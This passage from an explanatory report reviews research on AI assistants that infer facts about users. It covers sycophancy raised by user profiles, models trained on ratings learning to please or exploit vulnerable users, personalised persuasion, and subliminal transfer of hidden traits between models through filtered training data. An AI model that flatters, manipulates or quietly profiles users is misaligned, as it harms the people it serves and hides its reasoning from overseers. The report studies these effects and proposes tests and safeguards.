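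The researchers chose situations in which what users approve of differs from what benefits them, and they simulated the users with programs. Real developers combine ratings with many other signals. The study shows that targeting can arise without anyone intending it, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

It also complicates the lesson from Pappu and colleagues that a developer can limit memorisation by using private conversations only to train a reward model. If that reward model learns what earns a thumbs up, this approach could protect Dana's diagnosis but still train the assistant to please people like her at their own expense. Ratings from paid reviewers are safer in this respect, because the assistant usually has no information about the reviewer and can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

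### Agreement with a familiar user

A milder way to win approval is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often 14 models agreed with users they should have corrected or questioned. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and varied what the models saw beforehand.

| What the model saw before the message | Change in wrongful agreement, in percentage points |
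|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| A profile of a different user | Little change |
| A long conversation containing personal details | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| The user's profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| A long technical conversation alone | −1.45 |

A one-paragraph profile derived from user data had a larger effect than about 32,000 tokens of conversation. All 14 models became more agreeable when given the profile, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Developers can evidently build an assistant that has a profile of its user and still disagrees with them.

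An experiment with real people had similar results. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American students, then asked models for personal advice with and without this background. Adding a memory profile raised excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1.

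Jain and colleagues also asked two models to explain political topics. The explanations leaned further towards a participant's own views only when the model had inferred those views correctly. This is the most direct evidence that more accurate inferences can lead to more slanted answers, though it comes from a small group of participants.

Both studies gave personal information to models that were already trained, so neither shows the effect of training on such information. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined training separately. In three collections of human ratings, people preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often, and frequently because the user was right. Automated judges could also encourage agreement, since a scoring guide for "supportiveness" gave credit for validating the user's views. Across 20 values of this kind, models trained to promote the value agreed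 wrongly 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to do the opposite. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, so typical scoring guides may do less harm.

### Whether personal information persuades

The two best-known experiments on personalised persuasion seem to have conflicting results. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. The odds that a participant would move towards the opponent's position were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with those facts than when it was a human without them. If the odds had been even against the human, the probability would rise from 50% to 64%.

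In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. They concluded that personalisation affects a model's persuasiveness less than how developers train and prompt it. Post-training for persuasion increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting increased it by as much as 27%.

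Much of the disagreement arises because the headline figures compare different things. The 81% compares an informed GPT-4 with an uninformed person, so it reflects both the personal facts and any advantage GPT-4 had without them. Salvi and colleagues' sample was also small, and their confidence interval ran from 26% to 161%. A change in opinion also sounds larger when reported as a change in odds than when measured on a scale.

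There may be a real difference as well. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of relevant information. Knowing that someone is 45 and votes conservative may add little to a reply already full of arguments.

For political persuasion, the larger study provides better evidence, and it suggests that a profile does not make a chatbot irresistible. But neither experiment gave a model years of someone's email or tested personal decisions, such as whether to take out a loan after a bad month. A model that knew about the bad month might be much more persuasive than one that knew only the person's age. Google's new policy on personalised advertising gives the company a commercial reason to test this.

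Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. Like the therapy experiment, this suggests that what a developer rewards matters at least as much as the information the model has about the user.

### Traits that pass through summaries

Derived data can also carry traits of the model that wrote it, which Cloud and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) call subliminal learning. In the usual experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the lists, which never mention cats, and the student sometimes shows a preference for cats too.

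*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the student had to share a base model with the teacher, or closely match its behaviour, to pick up the teacher's obsession. Two models share a base if developers fine-tuned both from the same starting weights. A plausible explanation is that the obsession slightly shifts which numbers the teacher chooses, and a student with the same starting weights can imitate those choices most easily by changing in the same direction.

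A teacher model can also pass on its preferences through paraphrases, which are more like summaries than lists of numbers are. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it reword unrelated text. They filtered the results strictly to check that the meaning hadn't changed. Student models trained on the rewordings became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal, and the effect appeared even when the text expressed dislike of it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeated the result with another model and traced it to a single direction in the model's internal activity.

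This is relevant to Google because Gemini writes the summaries and inferences that Google trains on. If Google fine-tunes the same base model on them, Cloud and colleagues' condition is met. A newly pre-trained model should be less affected, although Vo and colleagues cite work in which ordinary language transferred a trait between different kinds of model.

The student model in these experiments picks up a trait of the summariser, so the results don't suggest that Dana's diagnosis would be passed on this way. But if an older Gemini tended to speculate about users' health, a newer one might pick up that tendency from the older model's summaries, even after a filter had removed every speculation. Nobody appears to have tested this. Most of the experiments concern favourite animals, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that they can't show whether a student has acquired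 the teacher's preference or just the idea of the animal. In tests on open models, the effect also tends to disappear when researchers train all the weights instead of a small added set.

If such a habit did pass from one model to another, it could be hard to detect. Vo and colleagues passed a preference for owls through ten generations of models, each trained only on numbers generated by the previous one. The tenth generation still named owls in 21.1% of its answers about animals. Without the standard instructions that precede each conversation, it never named owls, but the researchers could still detect the preference in its internal activity using a probe.

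### Why an assistant needs to know its user

Developers can object that an assistant that ignores who is asking would give worse and sometimes dangerous answers. A good answer about medicine doses depends on whether the user is a nurse or a parent. A chatbot that can't infer age will treat a 12-year-old like an adult, and one that can't recognise despair will miss a person in crisis. The age groups in Chen and colleagues' probes include children and adolescents, so the method that exposes profiling could also help protect minors.

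This is a strong argument for letting models infer some things about the people they are talking to, but a weaker one for training on inferences about every user, because a developer could instead train a separate classifier to detect a user's age or a crisis, using data from volunteers and invented conversations. The classifier could output a single warning that expires when the conversation ends. That would prompt the assistant to take care without giving it a profile to keep.

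Mistakes are also less harmful in these cases. Offering a helpline number to someone who is only having a bad day does little damage, but a stored note that the person is suicidal could do a lot. A developer can therefore justify acting on an uncertain inference about a crisis while refusing to save it or train on it.

### Safeguards against profiling

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
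|---|---|---|
| A profile that the user can read and edit | False or unwanted notes | Beliefs the model forms while answering |
| A limit on sensitive inferences | A written diagnosis | Answers that depend on an unwritten one |
| Tests that change only the user | Unequal treatment, even if the model never mentions it | Traits that nobody thought to vary |
| Ratings from people the model doesn't know | The incentive to exploit individual users | Flattery that works on almost everyone |

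Visible profiles are the easiest to provide. Jiang and colleagues' system keeps its notes in plain language, so a user could delete the one about the pollen allergy or correct a wrong guess about their diet. Chen and colleagues' dashboard shows estimates about the user that the chatbot never wrote down. In a study with 19 people, it helped users notice biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control. But it displays only the four traits its designers chose, and an outsider can't build a similar one for Gemini without access to the model's internal activity.

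A limit on sensitive inferences is more useful if it covers what the assistant does as well as what it writes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for correcting the user. Gemini doesn't need Dana's medical history to tell her whether a historical claim is true. Removing a belief from the model itself is harder. When Holmov and colleagues edited one of Llama's beliefs about a user, its other beliefs about the user also changed 37% of the time on average. Trying to erase an estimate of someone's health might therefore alter what the model assumes about their age or income.

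A tester can check for unequal treatment without knowing what the model has inferred about a user. Zhong and colleagues' design is a good starting point. They matched each well-known AI figure with an invented person who had the same employer, which separated the effect of a famous name from that of the workplace. A tester of Gemini could create pairs of mailboxes that differ only in a letter about debt, a cancer appointment or a sign of loneliness, then ask the same questions from each. If the lonely user gets more flattery, or the indebted one gets more offers of credit, the tester has found a problem even if the thinking steps never mention the loneliness or debt.

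Testers need to include many vulnerable users on purpose and report their results separately, because a random sample can hide the manipulation of a small group. If 2% of people are susceptible, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of them, and a model that manipulated all 20 would still treat 98% of the sample well. Williams and colleagues add that the test questions should resemble the developer's own training conversations, which only the developer has, because general benchmarks missed the behaviour.

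Google could run the same tests on two copies of Gemini, one trained on inferences about users and one trained without them. If the first copy was better at guessing facts about strangers but no more likely to flatter or pressure the vulnerable ones, Google would have a good answer to the charge that its training teaches manipulation, but it would still have to defend the improvement in profiling.
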